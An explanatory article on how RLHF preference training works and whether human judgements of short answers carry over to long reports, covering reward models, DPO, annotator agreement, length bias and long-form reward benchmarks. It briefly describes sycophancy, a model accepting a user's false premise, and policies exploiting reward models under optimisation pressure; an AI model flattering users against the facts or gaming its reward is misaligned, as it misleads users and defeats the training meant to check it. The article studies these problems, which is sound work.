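# Whether human preferences over short answers carry over to long text, and how RLHF is linked to verbosity and sycophancy

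## How preference training works and what transfer to long text means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer. Developers of chat models apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, usually, after some training on examples of good answers. People compare two answers to the same request and say which is better, and further training shifts the model towards the sort of answer they choose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than demonstrations written by experts.

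For years, most of the answers people compared were a few sentences long. Chat models now also write reports of several thousand words, and people's choices between short answers may not be a good guide for long ones.

### From pairs of answers to a score

Much of the standard method comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which a team at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The team started with a model already trained on human-written summaries. For each post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including the model, and hired people to pick the better of two. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, applied the method to open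 conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at every turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. For a separate harmlessness dataset, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

Training produces far more answers than people could ever read, so the next step is to build a stand-in for the human judge. Developers take a copy of the language model and replace the part that predicts the next piece of text with a layer that outputs a single number, the reward. They then adjust this reward model until its numbers fit the choices that people made. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two rewards into a probability:

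$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the reward. If the first answer has a reward of 1.5 and the second 0.5, the formula gives 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%, so the first answer should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each one. In the example, that loss is 0.31 if the person picked the first answer and 1.31 if they picked the second, so the less expected choice changes the model more.

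Only the gap between two rewards enters the formula, so adding 100 to both leaves the result at 73%. The pairs therefore fix an answer's reward only relative to other answers to the same prompt. A collection of pairs of thirty-word answers contains no direct evidence of how far apart the rewards of two ten-page answers should be, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Each label also applies to the whole text and doesn't record which sentence decided the choice. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, reports that annotators also marked how much better the winner was on a four-point scale, and that training widened the gap in reward for clear wins. This grade still applied to the whole answer.

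A classifier reward model outputs a single number. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a generative reward model, a language model that writes its score or choice as text, often after some reasoning. A classifier normally scores each answer separately. A generative model can do the same, or it can compare several answers and choose one. Some developers train a generative model specifically for grading, while others prompt a general language model, which is then called an AI judge.

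### Tuning the model against the score

The last step changes the chat model itself. In this setting researchers call it the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a prompt. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process would drift towards whatever text happens to get the highest number, sensible or otherwise. So the designers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

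$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In this expression $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 100 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm of that ratio is about 4.6, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.46 from the answer's reward. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps it close to the sort of text on which the reward model was trained.

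The model receives one reward per finished answer, however long the answer is, but the penalty adds up word by word. This is because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. They began from a known result: the policy that does best under the penalised reward is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

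In words, take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But the equation also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

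The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. It cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. The formula then expresses the probability of a human choice through the policy alone, so a developer can fit the policy directly to the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the current policy orders most wrongly. DPO saves a good deal of computation, but it learns from the same kind of pairs under the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so a lack of long answers in the data is as much a problem for it as for the older method.

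Best-of-N is simpler than either and needs no further training of the policy. It samples N answers, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest reward. OpenAI used it for WebGPT, a model that searched the web to answer questions, sampling 4, 16 or 64 answers at a time (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, against 58% for a version tuned with reinforcement learning. Meta made best-of-N part of training for Llama 2 by tuning the model on the highest-reward samples. "Optimisation pressure" is the general term for how hard any of these methods pushes towards high reward. A developer can increase it with a larger N, a smaller $\beta$ or longer training.

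### How long the answers were, and are

Researchers measure text length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output* that 4,000 tokens is about 2,600 English words.

By that measure, the founding data are very short. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summary had between 24 and 48 tokens, so that length would not sway judgements of quality. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the experiment and reported a median of 32 tokens for preferred summaries and 30 for rejected ones. The longest summary had 169 tokens. WebGPT's answers were longer, and the team called the task "long-form" question answering, by which it meant answers of a paragraph. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and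 colleagues, 2023) puts the average WebGPT answer at 169 tokens, slightly below the figure in *Llama 2*.

That paper lists average lengths for Meta's own data and several public datasets. Its successor, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the average for Meta's next generation of data.

| Preference data | What people compared | Average tokens per answer | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
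| OpenAI, Reddit summaries | Summaries of a post | 35 | *Llama 2* |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | Replies to provocation | 46 | *Llama 2* |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | Replies to requests | 88 | *Llama 2* |
| OpenAI, WebGPT | Answers with web references | 189 | *Llama 2* |
| Meta, for Llama 2 | Replies in conversation | 234 | *Llama 2* |
| Meta, for Llama 3 | Replies in conversation | 284 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |

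Answers grew longer over the years, but even those in the last row average fewer than 200 words. In that dataset, coding answers averaged 463 tokens and general English answers 271. The table includes only datasets whose statistics companies published, and answers in newer private data may well be longer.

The average reply in everyday use is still roughly as long as those annotators compared for Llama 3. *State of AI* (2026) analyses traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The average output there grew from about 150 tokens to 400 between early 2024 and late 2025, mostly because of reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards its answer.

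Reports from "deep research" systems, which search the web for many steps and then write up what they found, are much longer than the short answers used in preference training. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of such systems on professional questions, reports by two recent models, Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax M3, averaged about 2,250 and 1,900 words when the testers set no common length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes 200 reports from four commercial systems, with a median of about 9,600 tokens and a range from 2,000 to 158,000. Links can inflate these counts, so Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) removed web addresses before comparing lengths in *DeepResearch RewardBench*. Most of their reports have between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, about four to eighteen times the Llama 3 average.

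There is no agreed length at which text counts as "long-form." Huang, He and colleagues discard answers under 200 tokens, though the preferred answers in their collection average 3,208, while Wu and colleagues set the threshold for long output at 4,000. Several hundred words is a workable lower limit because it exceeds the average answer length in every dataset in the table.

It also matters whether the input or the output is long. A model that reads a 300-page contract and answers in one line has a long input and a short output, while a model asked to write a market report has a short input and a long output. Wu and colleagues describe two training sets that differ in this way. The average example in LongAlign-10k has 12,134 words of input and 169 of output, while the average example in LongWriter-6k has 262 words of input and 5,333 of output. They also counted 104 papers on long text at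 leading 2024 conferences and found only two about output.

Long prompts and long answers are especially easy to confuse when discussing reward models, because a reward model takes both the prompt and the answer as input. *LongRM* (2025) tests reward models on a question, a body of context and several candidate answers, and reports accuracy by context length. Such a test can measure whether a reward model can check an answer against a long document, but not whether it can judge a ten-page answer.

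### What "transfer" could mean

To ask whether preferences over short answers carry over to long text is really to ask three things, and the answers can differ.

People may judge long texts less reliably than short ones, and by different standards. On the Reddit summaries, hired labellers and researchers chose the same one 77% of the time. A reader can hold two thirty-word summaries in mind at once, but hardly two reports, each of which may contain dozens of facts to check. Even for a single paragraph, Nakano and colleagues thought it necessary to give judges references so that they would not have to research each claim themselves. Standards could also shift, since a tired reader might judge a report by its layout or opening page. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) has annotators assess three reports on relevance, coverage and citations separately, then rank them overall, which makes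 it possible to see how each criterion relates to the overall choice.

To test whether a reward model trained on pairs of short answers ranks long ones correctly, researchers can give it long answers that have already been ranked and count how often it picks the best. Liu and colleagues do this with 331 sets of two, three or four reports of nearly equal length. AI judges ranked the reports using detailed scoring criteria, and people with doctorates or in doctoral study then removed cases where they completely disagreed. The test is only as reliable as these rankings, so doubts about human judgement of long text also apply to its results.

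How well a policy tuned on short answers behaves when it writes at length depends on more than the quality of the reward model. A reward model that ranks ordinary reports correctly might still give a high score to an odd kind of report that appears only under strong optimisation pressure. The policy may also behave well at length even if the reward model judges long answers badly. If the developer never scores long answers during tuning, those errors never reach the policy, and its behaviour at length depends on what it learned before tuning and on how its short-answer habits generalise.

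The penalty for drift can fail to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, though that is part of its purpose, because it measures distance from the starting model. When a prompt asks for a report, the starting model also writes a report, so the policy can stay very close to it while both are far outside the range of the reward model's training pairs.

Verbosity and sycophancy have received particular attention because researchers have linked RLHF both to longer answers and to readier agreement with the user. Verbosity is length that adds nothing the user needs. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is enough, and a model that also recounts the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne is being verbose. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measures verbosity by writing a minimal sufficient answer for each prompt and counting the characters beyond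 it. Such an answer is easy to write for a question about a capital, but much harder to define for a report. Length bias, by contrast, is a human or automated judge's preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. Lambert, in *Beyond "Just Style"*, uses a wider term, "chattiness", which also covers bulleted lists, emojis and heavy formatting.

Sycophancy means endorsing or flattering the user against the facts or sound judgement. For example, a user writes, "I'm fairly sure the capital of Australia is Sydney," and the model agrees. If the user had written Canberra, agreeing would have been correct. Sycophancy may be harder to spot in a long report, because a model can accept a false premise in the request and write ten competent pages based on it without ever telling the user they are right.

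## Studies of people judging long texts

Few studies look at how people judge long text, and most are small, largely because the judging takes so long. An expert needs most of an hour to rank three research reports. Experts in these studies often disagree about which of two long texts is better, and they tend to choose the longer one. Agreement looks lower than it does for short answers, but much of the gap may come from differences in how researchers count ties and choose which texts to compare.

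### How often experts agree about reports

For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a team at the Allen Institute for AI hired five experts, most of them computer scientists, to rank reports that answered research questions in computer science. Each task showed one question and reports from three of six systems, including OpenAI's deep research tool, Perplexity and Elicit. The experts read each report on its own, then awarded gold, silver and bronze medals according to their own preference, with ties allowed. Each ranking contains three pairwise comparisons, so 200 rankings gave 600 pairs, and two experts judged every pair. A ranking took 45 to 50 minutes on average.

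The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. The team counted a tie against a clear choice as a disagreement, so there were three possible verdicts, and two people picking at random would agree about a third of the time. A footnote reports 82.9% agreement when a tie against a choice counts as half an agreement. That figure can't be right as described, because the experts disagreed on 45% of pairs, and counting every one of those as half an agreement would raise the total to only 77.5%. Counting a tie against a choice as full agreement could produce 82.9%. If the team did that, 27.9% of pairs were a tie against a choice, and the experts made opposite choices on only 17.1%.

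Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. The experts agreed 73.1% of the time on the two most distinct systems, which ranked first and last, and 55.3% of the time on the two best. Preference training often involves the harder kind of comparison, between answers from the same model or closely related ones.

The paper's agreement rate is lower than those it lists from other tests of research systems. OpenScholar and DeepResearch Bench report about 68%, and ResearchQA reports 84%. Each of those tests compared three or four systems. The Allen Institute team thinks its rate is lower partly because it compared more systems, several of them similar in quality, and partly because of how it treated ties. Agreement was also higher in *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on real professional tasks, where experts spent over an hour on the average comparison of finished work products and agreed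 71% of the time.

The Allen Institute team then compared the experts' rankings with scores from an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rated each report on coverage, relevance and two aspects of its citations. They measured the similarity of the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.40 when they averaged over all of a system's reports and ranked the systems, and 0.25 for individual reports. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.40 means that the two rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order, and 0.25 means 62.5%. On the pairs where both experts agreed, tau rose to 0.60 for systems and 0.36 for individual reports.

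Averaging helps because one reader's odd choice about one report has little effect across a hundred reports. The team concludes that overall preferences are useful for comparing systems but unreliable for checking the scores of single reports. That unreliability is a difficulty for RLHF, which requires a reward for each answer.

Much of the mismatch came from Elicit's reports, which the experts ranked lower than the AI judge did. Without them, the system-level tau rises to 0.70. The team had put all reports into one format to hide their origin and suspects that this made Elicit's harder to follow, in which case layout alone changed how the experts ranked a system.

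### What experts disagree about

Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting different things from an answer. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in seven fields to compare answers to questions from Reddit and explain each choice in writing. The answers averaged only around 100 words, which counted as long-form at the time, but the experts still spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

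One question was why men go bald on top and not at the sides. One answer covered hormones and exposure to the sun, while the other gave a single theory about tension in the scalp. The expert chose the first because it was more complete, but noted that both left out genetics. Someone who cared more about a clear explanation of one mechanism could reasonably have chosen the other. Xu and colleagues argue that such disagreement is not the experts' fault, because there is no agreed way to weigh completeness against concision or ease of reading.

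They also compared 50 of their experts' explanations with 50 from the crowdworkers who judged answers for WebGPT. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Experts were twice as likely to treat completeness as decisive, while crowdworkers more often cited concision and specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. The two groups judged answers to different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

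The experts who ranked research reports differed in similar ways. In the part of *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that also collected ratings on separate criteria, one expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another expert gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Greater expertise did not increase agreement with the AI judge, whose scores matched experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs when the questions were near their field and 57.3% when the experts had written the questions about topics they knew intimately. These figures come from only 60 and 75 pairs, respectively.

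Padding seems to have had little effect on the experts' overall choices. The AI judge's relevance score is the share of a report's paragraphs that directly address the question, so filler should lower it. But this score matched the experts' preference on only 34.5% of pairs, about what chance would give with three possible verdicts. The score is a noisy measure, because even when experts flagged irrelevant passages themselves, the AI judge's verdict on relevance matched theirs only about half the time. Still, a single overall choice may give very little information about whether a report is padded, which is one reason some developers split long texts into parts and judge each one.

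Annotators agree more when researchers ask them a narrower question. In *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024), annotators compared answers to exam and Reddit questions using a reference answer. They listed the key information in the reference, checked which answer contained more of it, and chose that answer or declared a tie. They could start only after reaching 90% consistency on a trial set, and each comparison took about seven minutes.

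Fan and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two people agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If two people choosing between two answers agree 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. Fan and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.65. Xu and colleagues, who used a closely related version, found values from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history.

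Length also predicted the choices much less well in this study. Always picking the longer answer matched the annotators' verdict 42.8% of the time in English and 52.6% in Chinese. In the data from Xu and colleagues, it matched the experts 68% of the time, almost as often as a version of GPT-3 trained to predict human choices (69%). The tie option accounts for some of the difference, because a rule that always picks the longer answer is wrong on every tie. But the instructions probably matter too, because judges who are checking for particular facts have less reason to be impressed by length. The drawback is that the reference has to contain everything important, and an answer gets no credit for a valuable point that the reference lacks.

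### Quick choices between long drafts

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study, with 51 lawyers who had a median of ten years' experience. Its 30 tasks came from a collection of realistic legal work, such as preparing questions for a first interview with a client or summarising a credit agreement. The researchers instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write drafts that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness. The drafts therefore had an intended order of quality that didn't depend on any lawyer's judgement. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic.

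In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers chose the draft from the higher level 66.9% of the time, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. For other tasks, the same lawyers produced 1,539 scores by grading each draft on a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, which experts had written for that task. The draft from the higher level scored higher in 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half, and scoring one draft took a median of 4.73 minutes.

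The difference looks far bigger after pooling. When Yang and colleagues combined all the lawyers' judgements on each task and ranked the three levels, the average correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics. The preference figure is high because independent errors cancel out. Suppose 17 lawyers compare two levels, and each has a 66.9% chance of choosing the better one. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. With rubrics, about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion were ties, so there was much less information to pool. This may be due more to these particular rubrics than to rubrics in general.

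Reward models also pool judgements, since they learn from many thousands of choices. This limits the damage from random disagreement between annotators, and a developer can reduce its effect further by collecting more labels. On short summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But pooling does not remove a preference that most annotators share. If most of them favour longer drafts, more labels will only reinforce the reward model's bias towards length.

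The lawyers cannot have read everything carefully in the time they took. *Howzat?* (2024), a study of experts judging hints for novice programmers, cites an average reading speed of 238 words per minute for non-fiction. At that speed, a person could read about 457 words in the median comparison time of 1.92 minutes. In half of the pairs, the drafts differed in length by at least 595 words, so reading the longer one alone would have taken more than 1.92 minutes. Each lawyer saw the same three drafts across three comparisons and could spread out the reading, but three median comparisons still allow for only about 1,370 words. The published ratios and differences suggest that each draft was very roughly 1,000 to 2,000 words long.

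Lawyers chose the better draft 70.8% of the time on tasks that took them at least the median time, against 64.9% on quicker ones. Skimming isn't always a mistake, because an experienced lawyer may spot a weak draft from its first page, but it becomes riskier if tuning teaches a model to write answers that convince people in a hurry.

People skip text even in short answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on screen so that 300 participants had to move the mouse over it to read. The 1,000 pairs of answers came from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and the answers averaged about 136 words. Participants disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers. They agreed with each other more when they went back to reread an answer, and less when they took a long time, probably because hard choices take longer. The researchers had left out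 the longest tenth of items to spare participants, so the study can't show how much of a ten-page report people would skip.

### What happened when the lengths were reversed

Length could also explain the lawyers' choices. The better draft was the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a lawyer who always chose the longer draft would have scored almost perfectly. Excellent drafts were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones.

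To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to return and judge 300 altered pairs. They kept each excellent draft and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, with the same quality instructions but a much higher word count. The target was

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

where $w_E$ is the length of the excellent draft and $w_B$ that of the original weaker one. If the excellent draft had 1,500 words and the weaker one 900, the new version would have about 2,100. The difference is still 600 words, but now in favour of the weaker draft.

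On these 300 pairs, the lawyers had originally chosen the excellent draft 70.3% of the time. After the reversal, they chose it 43.7% of the time, so most of their choices went to drafts written to a lower standard. The drop was larger against intermediate drafts, from 74.4% to 42.8%, than against good ones, from 64.2% to 45.0%.

The researchers used a simple model to separate length from everything else. It assumes that being longer helped the excellent draft exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it, and that nothing else changed:

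$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

$L$ is the part of the advantage associated with length, and $Q$ is the rest. $L$ is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so $Q$ is 7.0 points and about 66% of the advantage is associated with length. The full study had a smaller advantage, 16.9 points over chance. If the same share applies there, about 11 points are associated with length and about 6 with everything else.

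These estimates are rough because they come from 12 people. The 95% confidence interval for the share associated with length runs from about 44% to 94%.

Yang and colleagues do not call all of this bias. A legal draft may be longer because it covers exceptions and competing readings that a client needs to know about. When Claude had to write 2,100 words instead of 900, it may have added useful analysis that made the new draft better. Rewriting could also have changed the quality in other ways. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to measure the quality of the rewritten drafts without relying on judges who can see their length.

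In the original comparisons, the size of the length difference barely mattered. Lawyers chose the better draft 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences, which could be only a few words, and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest, which ranged from 962 to 3,171 words. If they were rewarding each additional piece of analysis, a bigger difference should have helped more. This makes it harder to explain their choices entirely by useful content, and fits better with people noticing which draft is longer and treating that as a sign of quality.

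The reversal also weakens the case for preferences over rubrics. Subtracting 11 points from the preference result lowers it from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the 54.2% for rubrics. Length may also have affected the rubric figure, but Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths only for preferences. Quick comparisons may have looked so accurate in good part because length and intended quality almost always went together.

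Length also affects judgements of very short texts. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, people's preference for their tuned model's summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5 points, to around 65%. The adjustment removed about a quarter of the model's advantage over chance, compared with two thirds for the legal drafts. But the researchers had kept the summaries within a narrow range of lengths, so length could influence judgements much less.

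### Agreement on short and long answers

Most of the agreement rates for short answers come from early work on RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labellers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

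| Study | What people compared | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of about 35 tokens | Trained labellers | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Replies to varied requests | Screened contractors | 72.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Answers of about 100 words | Experts | 80% |
| *GDPval* | Professional work products | Experts | 71% |
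| Yang and colleagues | Legal drafts | Lawyers | 55.3% |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Research reports | Experts | 55.0% |

The table seems to suggest that agreement drops sharply once texts get long, but these percentages don't measure the same thing.

How ties are counted makes a large difference to the agreement rate. Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison in which either person was indifferent, while the Allen Institute team kept them and counted a disagreement when only one person chose a tie. If the experts made opposite choices on 17.1% of report pairs, as the full-credit reading of the footnote implies, dropping all ties would put their agreement at no more than 76%. The figure depends on how many of their agreements were shared ties, which the paper does not report. If shared ties made up 10 of the 55 percentage points of agreement, the figure would be about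 72%, the same as for the Reddit summaries.

The figure for legal drafts, 55.3%, is low for another reason. Yang and colleagues generated 50 versions of each draft, so two lawyers who compared "excellent" with "good" on the same task had usually read different texts. The figure therefore measures how often they favoured the same level, not how often they would agree about the same two drafts. If each lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the better level, two of them would agree 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²), close to the observed rate.

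Agreement varies as much within studies as between them. On summaries, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries sampled from the same tuned model. The 20-point range is wider than the 18-point difference in agreement between the most distinct and the most similar pairs of research systems, and wider than the gap between most rows in the table.

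Training and instructions also raise agreement. Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed guidance and regular feedback, and dismissed those who performed worst. Researchers who discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95% of the time. The experts who ranked research reports were instead told to follow their own preferences, so that study partly measured how much those preferences differ.

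Some disagreement between two people comes from individuals being inconsistent in their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember details about their users, ten people judged pairs of answers and then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. An agreement rate of around 70% between two people therefore doesn't have to mean that they have different standards.

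The fairest test would have the same people judge short and long versions of the same material, with the same rules for ties. No published study seems to have done this. The closest is the length reversal by Yang and colleagues, in which the same lawyers compared the same excellent draft with a shorter one and later with a longer one. But it changed only which draft was longer, so it can't show whether people agree less when both texts are ten pages long than when both are a paragraph.

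## Tests of reward models on long outputs

Reward models rank long answers better than chance on most tests. In the one experiment that varied the length of the training text, classifiers ranked long answers about equally well whether they had trained on shorter or longer text. But scores depend heavily on who judged the answers and on whether the better answers are also longer.

### How Long-form RewardBench works

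Huang and colleagues built Long-form RewardBench from five kinds of task: open questions from Quora, questions to answer from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how clear each request was, and the researchers kept those that scored above 7 out of 10. More than 15 models then wrote answers.

AI judges supplied the labels for every task except mathematics. For each request, GPT-4o wrote a list of weighted criteria and scored the answers against them. The researchers picked one answer at random as the preferred one, along with three that had scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the preferred answer with each of the three, and the researchers kept the item only if the preferred answer clearly won every time. In mathematics, answers with a correct solution counted as better than those with a wrong one.

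A reward model gets an item right if it ranks the preferred answer above all three others, so guessing gives 25%. Mathematics items have only two answers because the researchers couldn't find three wrong solutions for every right one, so guessing gives 50% on those. The paper reports 1,816 items in total, but its counts for the five tasks add up to only 1,584. Most of the overall scores match an average weighted by those counts, and guessing would score about 32% on that average.

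Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a classifier with only 3 billion parameters, has the top score of 74.9%. GPT-4.1 follows with 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 with 74.4%. The lowest of the 22 listed models scores 60.9%. Generative models do best on mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reaches 90.2% and classifiers range from 65% to 79%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to generative models' ability to work through a solution in writing before judging it.

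The generative models got these scores by comparing all the candidates and choosing one. When they had to score each answer separately, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.6% to 40.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 69.0% to 29.2%. They often gave several answers the same score, which a classifier almost never does, and a tie between the preferred answer and a rejected one counts as a mistake. Ties are also a problem for RLHF, because tied rewards give the policy nothing to learn from.

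### Whether long answers are harder to rank

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models do much worse on long text than on text in general. The drop is large when measured against the original RewardBench, a widely used test whose answers average 195 tokens. The 16 of 22 models with scores on both tests average 89% on RewardBench and 69% on the long version.

But RewardBench uses pairs, and finding the best of four is harder. A model that ranks each pair correctly with probability $p$ has to do so three times to find the best of four. If the three comparisons were independent, its accuracy would be

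$$p^3 = 0.89^3 \approx 0.70$$

That is almost exactly the average on the long test. The calculation somewhat overstates the effect, because the three comparisons share the same preferred answer and so aren't independent, and because the mathematics items are already pairs. Still, the change of format could explain much of the drop even if length had no effect.

A better comparison is with *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the original RewardBench. Its requests are harder and mostly new, and it mostly uses sets of four answers. The answers average 312 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the preferred answers in Long-form RewardBench. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The same sixteen models average 70.5% on RewardBench 2 and 69.2% on the long test. For all 22 models, the averages are 71.8% and 70.2%. The large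 gap therefore appears mainly in comparison with the older, easier test.

Reward models may still judge long text slightly less well than short text, because random guessing scores higher on the long test and equal scores therefore imply weaker judgement there. Huang and colleagues also list a RewardBench 2 score of 74.5% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, while Malik and colleagues report 84.1%. With the higher figure, that model scores almost 13 points lower on long text, although the correction changes the 22-model average by less than half a point.

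Classifiers look weakest on long text in mathematics. Malik and colleagues trained one from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and it picks the right answer out of four on 69.9% of RewardBench 2's mathematics items. On the long solutions, which average about 6,000 tokens, it picks the right answer out of two only 72.3% of the time. But the long items include olympiad problems, while the shorter ones start at middle-school level, so difficulty may matter more than length.

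Comparing different tests can't isolate the effect of length, because the requests differ too. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, a paper by researchers mostly at Tsinghua University, provides a somewhat cleaner check. It divided the items in each of six datasets into quarters by length and measured the accuracy of four AI judges on each quarter. Accuracy generally fell with length for one set of research reports, for scientific surveys and for long chains of reasoning. On a second set of research reports, accuracy was highest in the second-shortest quarter. Some judges did better on longer creative writing, and medical reviews showed no clear pattern. Longer text is often harder to judge, but the type of text also matters.

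### Who decides which answer is better

The Tsinghua team criticises Long-form RewardBench for using AI judges to label a test of AI judges, which could favour models that share the labellers' biases. GPT-4o helped label the test but still came last among the 22 models. Its labels may differ from the choices it makes when it sees four answers side by side, because it scored answers against written criteria and Gemini then filtered the results. Other models could still benefit from biases they share with both labellers.

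Length is one likely bias in Long-form RewardBench. Preferred answers average 3,208 tokens and rejected ones 2,741, a difference of 17%. The many mathematics items, where the two averages differ by only 5%, pull the overall figure down. In the four tasks with AI labels, preferred answers are 33% to 55% longer. Huang and colleagues reasonably argue that detail is valuable in long text, but a reward model that simply favours length would still get many of these items right.

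Liu and colleagues removed most of this advantage in DeepResearch RewardBench by comparing only reports whose lengths were within 10% of each other. They also left out sets with large differences in quality. On pairs of reports, GPT-4.1 agreed with the ranking 91.9% of the time, and the best classifier agreed 68.1% of the time. The classifier that came first on Long-form RewardBench scored 64.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

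Classifiers may have done worse because they could no longer use length, but this test also favours certain generative models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini produced the rankings, and Kimi K2 Thinking checked some of them. Two of the top scorers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 Instruct, are close relatives of models used in this process. The results also vary strangely with the number of reports. With three reports instead of two, GPT-4.1's accuracy at finding the best one falls to 60.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rises from 81.9% to 91.3%.

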